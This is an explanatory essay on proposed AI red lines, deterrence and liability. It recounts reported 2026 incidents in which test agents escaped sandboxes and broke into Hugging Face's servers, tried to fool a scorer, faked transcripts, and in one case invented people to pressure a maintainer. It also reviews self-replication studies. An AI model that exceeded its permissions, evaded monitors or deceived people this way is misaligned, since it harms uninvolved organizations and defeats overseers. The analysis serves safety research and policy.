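# Red lines on AI system behavior and red lines on state conduct

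## What is a red line on AI behavior, and how does it differ from one on state conduct?

In international politics, a red line is a publicly stated limit. Whoever draws it declares that crossing it is unacceptable and should bring a response. Governments have long drawn red lines around the acts of other governments, such as invading an ally, testing a nuclear weapon or using poison gas. More recently, scientists, campaigners and some politicians have applied the phrase to artificial intelligence. Some of the red lines they propose are familiar because they limit what people do with AI. Others limit what an AI system does, such as copying itself to another computer without permission, which it may do without anyone ordering it to.

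A use red line forbids something people do with an AI system, such as watching a whole population through street cameras. A behavior red line forbids something the AI system does, whether or not a person asked for it. A conduct red line, the older kind used in diplomacy, forbids something a state decides to do.

### How a red line works between states

In August 2012 President Barack Obama told reporters that the movement or use of chemical weapons in Syria's civil war would cross a red line for the United States and change his thinking about military force. He named an act and threatened a vague response. He was addressing mainly Bashar al-Assad's government, and he assumed that Assad had a choice that the threat might influence. A year later a sarin attack near Damascus killed many hundreds of people. Obama blamed Assad's forces and prepared air strikes, then accepted a Russian proposal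 under which Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and gave up its declared stockpile. Critics call the red line a failure because the attack happened and no strike followed. Defenders reply that the threat removed more weapons than bombing would have. Both groups assume that there was a government in Damascus that could be threatened.

Strategists distinguish two ways of changing such a person's mind. Deterrence by punishment discourages an act by threatening to punish it afterwards, as Obama's warning did. Deterrence by denial discourages an act by making it likely to fail. For example, an enemy has less reason to use gas against soldiers who have gas masks and protective suits. Both require the opponent to anticipate a result and choose accordingly. If the opponent doesn't weigh consequences at all, a threat of punishment has no effect, but gas masks still protect the soldiers wearing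 them.

### The lines that scientists and campaigners have proposed

The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as the Beijing statement, is an early list of red lines for AI. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings among leading scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere, produced it in March 2024. An AI system is the grammatical subject of all five entries. No system should be able to copy or improve itself unless a human explicitly approves and helps, and this includes creating new systems of similar or greater ability. No system should act to increase its power and influence unduly, substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm. The last entry protects the other four by stating that no system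 should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross them.

The scientists added an enforcement plan that applies only to people and institutions. It includes no threats against the AI system and no threats of war. Governments would register the largest models and training runs. Countries would gain access to global markets only if an international audit found their domestic rules up to standard. Developers would have to show by experiment, quantitative guarantee or mathematical proof that their systems will stay within the lines.

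A year later, in March 2025, the World Economic Forum published *AI red lines*, written by members of its council on the future of AI, including the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. The nine red lines it lists again include self-replication, breaking into computer systems and advice on weapons of mass destruction, along with physical attacks on humans, posing as a human, defamation, unauthorized surveillance, disclosure of private information and discrimination. The council members wanted a good red line to be clear, obviously justified and the same everywhere, but they conceded that several of their examples do not meet these criteria. Defamation law varies from country to country, and what counts as advice on a weapon depends on how much the person asking already knows. The members offered the list for discussion and did not recommend that regulators adopt all of it.

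The proposal with the most prominent supporters is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign that two civil-society organizations, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched during the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025. By mid-2026 it had more than 300 prominent signatories, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, and more than 90 organizations. It urged governments to agree on red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. The campaign endorses no particular line but gives examples for both uses and behaviors. The uses include AI control of nuclear launches, lethal autonomous weapons, mass surveillance and social scoring. The behaviors are self-replication, help with weapons of mass destruction, and the release of agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure. The campaign also lists under behaviors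 a "termination principle" against developing any system that people could not shut down at once if they lost control of it.

All three texts have a red line on self-replication, but they forbid different things. The Beijing scientists wrote that no system should be *able* to copy itself without approval. The Forum's council wrote that systems must not *do* it. The campaigners would prohibit people from *developing and deploying* systems that can. A system that had the ability and never used it would breach the Beijing wording but not the Forum's. The campaign lists its rule under behaviors, but the rule applies to companies. These differences suggest that a rule about AI behavior can easily become a rule about developers.

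### What governments had done by December 2026

The campaigners sketched a route to their deadline. States would endorse some first lines at the AI summit in India in February 2026 and define more at a UN dialogue in Geneva in July. By the end of the year they would either start a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or issue a ministerial statement opening talks on a treaty. (Opening talks is a good deal less than the enforceable agreement in the campaign's headline demand, and the campaigners do not explain the gap.)

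By early December 2026 governments had concluded no such agreement. Nearly 170 states took part in the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), a review of the participants' statements by legal scholars, found little common ground on principles of governance and almost nothing about where states might address AI as a risk to peace and security. The recurring theme was access to the technology. The Dialogue meets again in May 2027.

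In September a group of leaders went further in a joint text, which the Finnish president's office published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). "Frontier" models are the most capable at a given time. The leaders wrote that AI systems had recently bypassed testing safeguards and gained unauthorized access to real-world systems, and that AI must remain under human control. They asked for mandatory testing before release, shared reports of serious incidents, and work towards an international institution that could set standards and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. They did not list any prohibitions. Leaders and ministers of 21 countries and the European Commission had signed when the Dutch government released the text. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan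 and India had not.

The UN Security Council discussed the subject the next day, and the major powers disagreed. The American representative rejected international controls on AI, while China called for shared governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). Russia's delegate said that keeping AI under human control matters most but that each state should choose its own controls, as Shang and Tan (2026) reported in Chinese for the news agency Xinhua. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, suggested narrow agreements that every country could support. His example, in Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), was a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, which is a use red line.

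Nine governments and nine companies signed a further text, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), in Paris on 9 November. The British, French and Japanese leaders signed, but not the American or Chinese leaders. In the version the Dutch government published, the signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models. They also list loss of control among the risks, meaning that people can no longer direct, correct or stop a system. The developers commit to mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use. This is close in substance to the campaigners' termination principle, but the declaration does not forbid developing a system that those mechanisms would fail to shut down.

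Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking states to begin discussions on a framework for managing AI risks, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted them to finish it within a year, which would be about eleven months after the campaign's deadline. So governments have started to set up the tests, outside evaluation and incident reporting that a red line on AI behavior would need, but they have not set the red line itself.

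### Uses, behaviors and the case for acting beforehand

According to the Forum's council, a use red line restrains a person who might misuse AI, while a behavior red line binds the system even when it is serving a legitimate request. For example, an AI agent must not spy through other people's webcams, even if doing so would help its user with a legitimate task. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI site, applies both kinds of red line to surveillance. Under a use red line on mass surveillance, the system may be capable of surveillance, but the law forbids anyone to deploy it for that purpose. Under a behavior red line, the developer must build the system so that it will not track the neighbors for a householder worried about burglars, and so that users cannot get around this restriction with clever prompts.

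The categories overlap. If a criminal tells an AI agent to break into a bank and it does, both the criminal and the agent have crossed a line, and existing law already covers the criminal. Red lines on AI behavior are most useful when there is no criminal and the agent breaks in because doing so is a convenient step towards some innocent goal. Such a breach, which no government and usually no developer ordered or wanted, is an unintended crossing.

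This is why advocates want behavior red lines to work mainly before a violation occurs. The Forum's council expects governments to enforce use red lines like other rules for human conduct, with penalties after a violation. For behavior red lines, advocates look to the regulation of dangerous technology, which relies on licensing, certification and design requirements before deployment, with penalties as a supplement. A developer might have to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated purpose. The OECD essay compares behavior red lines to the safeguards against reactor meltdowns and mechanical failures in aircraft. It gives penalties less weight, arguing that fines, liability and even criminal sanctions "cannot deter behaviours that lead to irreversible loss of human control".

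That last claim conflates two ideas. The first is that punishment comes too late when the harm is irreversible. That is true, but it is also true of nuclear war, which governments have tried to deter with threats for decades. A threat can only deter an act before it happens. The second idea is that nobody chose the harm, so there is no decision for a threat to change. This is the stronger argument, and it doesn't depend on how bad the outcome is, so it would apply equally to a small, reversible crossing.

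Some people who call for AI red lines have different crossings in mind. Global Partners' *Drawing the Line* (2026) set out a digital-rights organization's demands before the Geneva meeting. Its examples were biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, predictive policing and systems built to manipulate people. It reserved the term "red line" for harms inherent in a system's purpose, which no safeguard could cure. An AI system that copies itself by accident hardly meets that definition, since the natural remedy is a better safeguard. People who demand red lines may therefore disagree about whether engineering can satisfy them.

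### Three bans compared

The table compares a red line on state conduct with one on AI use and one on AI behavior. The red line on nuclear launches already has some diplomatic standing. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* recounts that in 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons.

| | Using chemical weapons | Letting AI decide on a nuclear launch | Autonomous replication |
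|---|---|---|---|
| **Who acts** | A state's armed forces | An AI system inside a state's chain of command | An AI system |
| **Who decides** | The government | The government that hands over the authority | Possibly nobody; a developer decided earlier to build and run the system |
| **Is intent part of the breach?** | Yes; a government uses a weapon on purpose | Yes for handing over the authority, though not for a launch that follows | No; an unapproved copy is a breach whoever wanted it |
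| **Who receives the threat** | The government | The government | Unclear: the developer or its government, neither of which made the copy |

The nuclear case shows that the presence of a machine does not cause the difficulty. An AI system could do something terrible in that case too, but the ban applies to an earlier human decision, so a president can keep the promise by never giving the order. A president cannot give the same kind of promise that a system in a company's data center will not copy itself, and a government can at most promise to take care and make its companies do the same.

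A red line on AI behavior therefore has no counterpart to Assad in 2012, and it is not obvious whom a threat would deter. The developer may have worked hard to prevent the crossing, and its government may learn of it from the news. It is also hard to say who is responsible afterwards. An interviewer in Barbados asked Prime Minister Mia Mottley whether a frontier laboratory should have to pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in her country, and she said yes, allAfrica reports. Her answer does not settle what the laboratory's home government would owe, if anything. Deterrence may also not apply, because it supposes that one side might want what the other fears, and an AI system that escapes human control may be something neither side wants.

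## Has an AI system crossed such a line without being told to?

Yes, this has happened in at least one well-documented case. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers and had no part in the test. (An agent here is a language model that takes actions on a computer, over many steps, to complete a task.) The agents crossed the proposed line against unauthorized access, but there is no evidence that they copied themselves. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* (Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, 2026) calls this the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved organization from start to finish on their own. Anthropic soon found older cases in its own records.

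### The break-in at Hugging Face

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can exploit software weaknesses. In each task, an agent must use one specified weakness in a program to retrieve secret data, called the flag. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. It ran the agents in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) without direct internet access and intended each agent to work alone.

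Much of what outsiders know about the agents' behavior comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The investigators, from the AI evaluator METR and the safety organization Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning the models wrote before acting. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells to the public. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to use GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading, and they warn that it made mistakes and tended to interpret the agents' behavior charitably.

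The trouble had started in training, two months earlier. On 12 May, according to OpenAI's technical report, an agent that lacked a file it needed left a note for other agents in a shared internal service. Others found the note and began to leave their own. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet without permission, and an internal team noticed at about that time. A security alert on 27 June led staff to similar activity, but those on call advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 4 July the agents' traffic knocked out the service. OpenAI took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and later rebuilt the service, which erased the notes. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

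On 8 July agents exploited another software flaw to reach the internet and set up a new message board. The agent that started the main board had concluded that its task was impossible. It may well have been right, because ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. About 1,200 agents eventually used the board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had worked out how to calculate the correct flags without solving the tasks. However, they concluded from the published ExploitGym paper that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained each flag, and they spent the next days looking for ways to fool it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags and received full marks.

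The agents' search for clues about the scorer led them to Hugging Face. On 10 July an agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online, and posted them on the board. Early on 11 July the same agent got a Hugging Face server to return internal files, and that afternoon another agent ran its own commands there. About 700 agents joined the attack. OpenAI says they went from running code in one place to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

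Hugging Face's own monitoring, which uses language models to sort security alerts, flagged the intrusion, and the company shut the agents out on 13 July. It announced the attack publicly on 16 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the attack to an autonomous agent system, but the company did not yet know whose it was. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alert prompted OpenAI to investigate its agents, and on 20 July it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials the agents had collected. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in, so the companies discovered that they were investigating the same event. OpenAI (2026) publicly acknowledged its models' role on 21 July.

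Published accounts differ slightly on the dates. Covino and colleagues put the escape at about 9 July and OpenAI's discovery at 18 or 19 July. OpenAI's later report dates the first internet access to 8 July, a further breach of its network controls to the night of the 9th, and the alert to the 19th. Hugging Face's technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. It begins two days before the break-in because it includes the agents' preparations on an outside computer they had taken over. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) reprints its summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. According to that summary, the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets, apparently connected with ExploitGym and a similar test.

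OpenAI had told the agents to hack only a particular program through a particular weakness. No human told them to attack Hugging Face, but they gave one another instructions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that hesitated because its task did not cover real infrastructure. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first one carried on. A few agents refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical". But more than 90 percent of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack took part.

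### Other incidents that summer

In response to OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and published the results on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In six runs, the earliest in April, its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with the outside firm that provided the test environment.

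The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. In all four runs it eventually recognized that the company was real and continued anyway. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran. It had noted that this would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic cautions against reading a trend into three uncontrolled cases. The two organizations it was able to reach had not noticed anything before it notified them.

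The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident between 25 and 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise. In 10 of them, agents went outside the exercise and took a total of 19 actions on the live internet, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm but said harm was narrowly avoided in several cases.

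These incidents were part of a wider pattern. METR had already documented dozens of others across the major AI companies, as The Decoder reported.

### Can a model copy itself?

To copy itself, a model has to transfer its weights, the numbers it learned in training, to another machine and start the software that runs them there. In March 2025, Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University reported that 11 of the 32 AI systems they tested could do this, including one small enough for a personal computer. They also reported that in some trials a system copied itself without being explicitly told to. These trials are the closest thing to evidence of unrequested replication, but the experiments were designed to look for it, and the systems did not have to break into the machine that received the copy.

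A month later, AISI published a more cautious test, RepliBench, which divided replication into component tasks and used simulated payment processors and cloud providers where possible. The tasks fell into 20 families, such as obtaining computing power, copying out model weights and keeping a copy running. The best of the five models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of the families, and in 9 when given the hardest versions of the tasks. It struggled with identity checks and with keeping copies running. A model that fails the component tasks probably cannot replicate, but one that passes them all might still fail to combine them.

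In May 2026, Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested whether AI agents could hack into a server and replicate a model there. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), agents broke into a vulnerable test server, installed a model's weights and the software to run them, and started a working replica. The replica could then attack another machine, and the researchers demonstrated a chain of three hops from one machine to the next. Qwen3.6-27B, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, succeeded in 33 percent of attempts. A larger Qwen model succeeded in 6 to 19 percent.

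Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a success rate of 81 percent, against about 5 percent for Opus 4, released in May 2025. Claude cannot read its own weights, so the researchers had it install a copy of Qwen, another company's model, as The Decoder explains. The prompt also told the agents to replicate, so the 81 percent figure measures ability and doesn't estimate how often a model would copy itself unasked. Outside experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worried more about criminals using such agents to automate familiar attacks.

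Testing for unrequested copying requires a situation in which a copy would be useful but nobody has asked for one. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a step toward such a test. An agent runs a service while an automated process repeatedly shuts parts of it down to reclaim computing resources, and testers can see whether the agent makes copies to stay in operation.

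A model might also reproduce without copying its weights. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) investigates whether a tiny model, with at most about 1.2 million parameters, can write out a program that trains an offspring able to do the same. A ban that mentioned only copying weights would miss this kind of reproduction. The Beijing scientists anticipated something like it by including the creation of new systems of similar ability in their red line on replication.

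### Which lines did the July agents cross?

The agents clearly crossed the line on unauthorized access proposed by the World Economic Forum's council, which is that AI systems must not break into computer systems. The Beijing statement is harder to apply because it concerns cyberattacks that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm, and the known damage at Hugging Face may fall short of that. But the statement forbids even the ability to carry out such an attack, and agents with administrator-level access to a company's production systems could presumably have done much more than look for test data.

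Whether the agents crossed the line on deception depends on who has to be deceived. They learned to make their transcripts show one command while they ran another, and about 7 percent of the transcripts investigators examined contained such fakes. All the fakes the investigators found were small trials. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer and only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive humans. One of the worst examples was a malicious code change with a misleading description.

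The Beijing scientists wanted to forbid systems that consistently mislead their designers or regulators about crossing the other lines. Arguably the agents did not do this, since they were trying to get a high score and wrote their plans openly in their reasoning. But designers learn what a model can do largely from test scores and transcripts, so an agent that falsifies them misleads the designers too, whatever its aim. The AISI case involved clearer deception of a person, although that person was a software maintainer, not a designer or regulator.

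The evidence on power-seeking is similarly mixed. The agents collected passwords, created administrator accounts and took over outside computers. According to OpenAI, some stopped thinking about their own tasks and pursued access and credentials that might be useful to the group. That sounds like the undue increase in power that the Beijing statement forbids. OpenAI had earlier described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test, and at least one leading agent seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face once its helpers found no link to the target programs there. Such a narrow goal does not settle whether the agents were seeking power, because theorists who worry about power-seeking have long argued that an AI system would seek power as a means to some ordinary goal. A stronger objection is that a few days of stolen access may be too little to count as "undue" power, a term the Beijing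 scientists left undefined.

There is no sign that the agents crossed the line on replication. OpenAI's account describes credentials, data and code moving between companies, but no model weights. The large number of agents is not evidence of replication, because OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them itself. The agent that started the main board did send its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a larger computing budget, and the newcomer went on to direct hundreds of others, but it was already running when the notes arrived. Anthropic states explicitly that Claude did not copy itself out in any of its three incidents.

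The July events did not involve help with weapons of mass destruction either. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* also proposes a ban on systems that people could not shut down immediately after losing control. OpenAI stopped its agents, but it took days. It began ending the test runs within hours of the alert on 19 July and reported that all work with that family of models was shut down by 23 July, but then found one more version running on 29 July. The larger delay came earlier, when agents had unauthorized internet access for eleven days and nobody at OpenAI was trying to stop them.

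### A warning, or a badly sealed test?

Some security specialists were unimpressed. Thomas Ptacek, quoted in Willison (2026), thought that a freely available model from 2025 could have escaped and hacked its way through most networks. "This is only surprising because you assume OpenAI has sounder sandboxes," he wrote. On this view, the incident shows poor containment, because OpenAI disabled the safeguards, told its models to hack and failed to watch them. OpenAI's later experiments lend this some support. The models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when OpenAI ran them with the standing instructions and software that ChatGPT customers get. OpenAI also found that its existing monitors of written reasoning, which it had not applied to these tests, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

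OpenAI nevertheless called the incident a "warning shot", as did Covino and colleagues. One of the METR and Redwood investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it might be the last such warning. Researchers told Axios that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026).

Poor containment explains how the agents got out, but not why they then attacked a stranger's servers. Nor does it explain the AISI incident, where AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access and some of them used it to deceive people. In July, Anthropic judged its own incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning a failure to give the model the right goals. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it added two alignment problems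 to its explanation: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

Anthropic also tested a possible cause of such behavior. It deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed exercises in which cheating could earn a reward, then placed it in simulations based partly on the summer's incidents. The model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack other companies' systems, and it would also give advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Neither the same model before this training nor Anthropic's public models misbehaved as much. This suggests that training can produce the tendency and that better training can reduce it, although Anthropic doesn't believe that cheating in training is the only cause.

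The two readings are compatible, and the evidence supports both. Stronger containment would probably have kept the agents away from Hugging Face, and better-trained agents would have stayed away even without it. The incident still matters even though the safeguards were off, because developers and government testers switch them off on purpose to find out what a model can do before its public release. The most capable models therefore spend some time running without safeguards.

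## Can the threat of punishment prevent a crossing nobody chose?

Nobody at OpenAI decided to attack Hugging Face, but the threat of punishment might have changed earlier decisions, such as switching off the hacking filters or letting a run continue after the security alert on 27 June. Such a threat can prevent an unintended crossing only if it makes people more careful weeks or months beforehand.

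### Seven conditions for deterrence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, has published a checklist for judging whether a threat can deter. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) applies it to a proposal for states to sabotage each other's AI projects, and draws on the work of the political scientist Michael Mazarr. Deterrence requires that:

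1. nobody can take the unwanted action without crossing the red line;
2. the deterrer can monitor the red line;
3. the deterrer can communicate it clearly;
4. the other side believes that the deterrer is able to carry out the threat;
5. the other side believes that the deterrer is willing to do so;
6. the threatened cost outweighs what the other side stands to gain;
7. the other side responds to costs and benefits.

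MIRI illustrates its terms with the American effort to deter China from invading Taiwan. China's leaders may want the island, they know that an attack could bring war and sanctions, and they can decide not to attack. An AI agent that breaks into a company's servers without being told to meets some of these conditions but not all.

A ban on unauthorized access prohibits the harmful act itself, so no agent can do the harm without crossing the line. The rule is also easy for a government to understand, and much easier to communicate than a ban on gaining "undue" power. Monitoring is less reliable. Hugging Face could not tell at first whose agents had broken in, and two of the organizations that Anthropic's models attacked had not noticed.

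Governments can fine companies and impose sanctions on countries, but their willingness to do so over an accident is more doubtful. A government that punishes another for an accident loses trade and goodwill, as it would with any punishment. It may also have to punish an ally that tried to prevent the accident, or the country that suffered most from it. Leaders who expect sympathy after an accident will take the threat of punishment less seriously.

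China might gain Taiwan, so the threatened punishment has to be large to deter it. OpenAI gained nothing from the attack on Hugging Face, so even a small fine would have outweighed the gain. The attack still happened, because nobody at OpenAI had weighed one against the other. MIRI requires only that the party under threat consider what it stands to lose and gain when it decides, not that it be perfectly rational. OpenAI presumably does this all the time, but it did not decide to carry out this attack.

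The checklist fits better if the unwanted action is an earlier one, such as testing a hacking agent without monitoring its reasoning. A developer chooses to do this and benefits because the test starts sooner and costs less, and a large enough penalty could outweigh that benefit. But violations would be even harder to detect, because outsiders can see a break-in more easily than carelessness inside a company. If governments punish only the crossings, they will miss some careless developers who were lucky and punish some careful ones who weren't.

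### Could a threat deter the AI system itself?

The July agents did make choices, so a threat could be aimed at them instead of their developer. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, a paper from the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) doubt that threats would work against a powerful system outside human control. Such a system may not perceive threats, weigh consequences or change its behavior to avoid punishment. Once it could copy itself and secure its own computing power and energy, economic sanctions, lawsuits and even bombs might have little effect on it. The paper recommends instead monitoring for rogue systems, keeping defensive plans out of the material that AI models learn from, and preparing teams to respond.

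The most developed reply is in *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), which argues that the law can give AI agents incentives whether or not they feel anything. An agent that competently pursues a goal will avoid a harmful act if the sanction would set the goal back more than the act would advance it. Fines would matter to such an agent because almost any goal requires money and computing power. *How to Count AIs* locates the difficulty in identifying which AI committed the act. A single request might set seventeen copies of one model to work alongside several other companies' models, and some of these may no longer exist when investigators arrive. If the sanction falls on a different agent, the one responsible has no reason to change.

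Their solution is the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI agents run. It could hold money, sign contracts and pay damages, and each of its legal acts would need a digital certificate. The agents in charge would have a reason to keep out any agent likely to get the company sued, and badly run A-corps would go out of business. This might well deter agents that depend on lawful property. It would do less to deter the agents that worry Generous and colleagues, which steal what they need, as the July agents did when they took over outside computers.

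Some sanctions can be applied to an AI agent itself rather than to a company. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) lists several for agents that conspire with one another. Operators could lower an agent's reward, cut off its access to tools, shared memory or communication channels, or exclude it from the network, with harsher measures for repeat offenders. But several of these would work even on an agent indifferent to punishment. Disconnecting an agent prevents it from attacking anyone over the network, which is denial rather than punishment. A reward penalty during training can change an agent's tendencies directly, without the agent reasoning about the consequences of misbehaving.

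*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 30 November 2026) tested punishment more directly, in a simulated town whose inhabitants all ran on xAI's model Grok. The agents could punch or intimidate each other, steal, and set fire to buildings, and their victims could report them. Victims proved 92 percent of their reports when they had a signed record of every action, compared with 42 percent when they had only witnesses. Crime was lower with the record in four of five paired runs, so more reliable proof may have restrained some agents.

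In one of the studies, the threat of punishment did not restrain the main offender, an agent that committed at least 86 percent of the crimes and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. The median time from a sanction to the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time, and offenders went on to attack the agents who had reported them. Software that blocked criminal actions before they took effect necessarily reduced crime to zero. The researchers used only one model, had designed the record system themselves, and gave the main offender a prompt that incited it to conflict. An agent with ordinary instructions might respond better to punishment.

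The July agents did respond to a penalty they expected. They expected a scorer to reject flags obtained by cheating, so they looked for ways to fool it instead of stopping. An AI system may therefore be sensitive to a threat and still respond by evading detection.

### How much care would a penalty buy?

People who fear a penalty can take more care. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) models how someone who might cause an accident chooses a level of care, which is costly but makes the accident less likely. The best level minimizes the cost of care plus the expected loss from accidents. The same reasoning applies to a state that oversees AI developers. The numbers below are illustrative, since nobody has measured how the chance of a crossing falls with care.

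Suppose that the state spends x on care, in billions of dollars, and that the chance of a crossing is p(x) = 0.1·e^(−x). With no care the chance is 10 percent, and each further billion cuts it by about 63 percent. A crossing costs the state itself L. With probability q, other states then impose a penalty F. The state's total expected cost is:

x + p(x)·(L + qF)

More care is worth buying as long as it saves more than it costs. On this curve an extra dollar of care reduces the expected loss by p(x)·(L + qF) dollars, so the state stops when that figure has fallen to 1. The chance of a crossing is then:

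p = 1/(L + qF)

(If L + qF is below 10, no care is worth buying and the chance stays at 10 percent.)

| State's own loss (L) | Expected penalty for a crossing (qF) | Spending on care (x) | Chance of a crossing (p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 2.3 | 1% |
| 100 | 100 | 3.0 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 900 | 4.6 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0 | 6.9 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 6.9 | 0.0099% |
| 10,000 | 900 | 7.0 | 0.0092% |

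In one example, a crossing costs the state 100 and other countries 900. Without a penalty, the state ignores the harm abroad and accepts a 1 percent risk. An expected penalty of 900 makes it count that harm and cuts the risk to 0.1 percent. A state that would itself lose 10,000 already has a strong reason to be careful. An expected penalty of 100 would halve the first state's risk but lower this one's by only about 1 percent. Penalties therefore help most when the harm falls on others and least when the state shares in the catastrophe.

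A state may fear the catastrophe and still misjudge its likelihood. Suppose the state with 10,000 to lose believes that, at every level of care, the risk is a tenth of its true size. It spends 4.6 instead of 6.9 and thinks it has reduced the chance of catastrophe to 0.01 percent, when the true chance is 0.1 percent. A penalty is a poor remedy because the state also underestimates the chance that it will be punished. Restoring the original level of care would take an expected penalty of 90,000, nine times the state's own loss from the catastrophe. Convincing the state of the true risk would have the same effect without a penalty.

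A shared catastrophe harms other countries as well as the state that causes it. If the rest of the world would lose 90,000 and the state 10,000, even a state that judges the odds correctly will accept ten times the risk that the world as a whole would choose. An expected penalty of 90,000 would again correct this in principle, but nobody could collect such a sum from a country that had just suffered the catastrophe.

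### Strict liability, and offenders who cannot pay

Within a country, liability law is the usual way to make people pay for harm to others. Under a negligence rule, people who cause an accident pay only if they took too little care, while under strict liability they pay regardless. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) showed that the difference matters even when everyone is careful. Careful drivers still hit pedestrians occasionally, and the more they drive, the more often it happens. Under negligence they pay nothing for these accidents, so they may set off on a whim without considering the danger to others. Strict liability gives them a reason to consider that danger when deciding whether to drive.

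An AI developer under a negligence rule could likewise take due care in every test of a hacking agent and still run too many tests. Strict liability would encourage it to run fewer, or to leave out the most dangerous ones. This result assumes that victims can do little to protect themselves. Shavell proved that when victims can protect themselves, no rule based on the harm and on each side's care will lead both sides to take enough care and limit their risky activity to the right level. The July break-in partly fits this case, because the agents used credentials that Hugging Face's own users had left exposed online.

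The offender may also be "judgment proof", the legal term for someone who cannot pay the damages. Shavell points out that a person with $30,000 has no more to fear from liability for $100,000 than for $30,000. An electricity company worth $100 million might spend too little on the safety of a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars' worth of damage. Under strict liability, injurers with fewer assets take less care, and those with very few take none. A small AI developer is in the same position, and even the largest could not pay for a global catastrophe.

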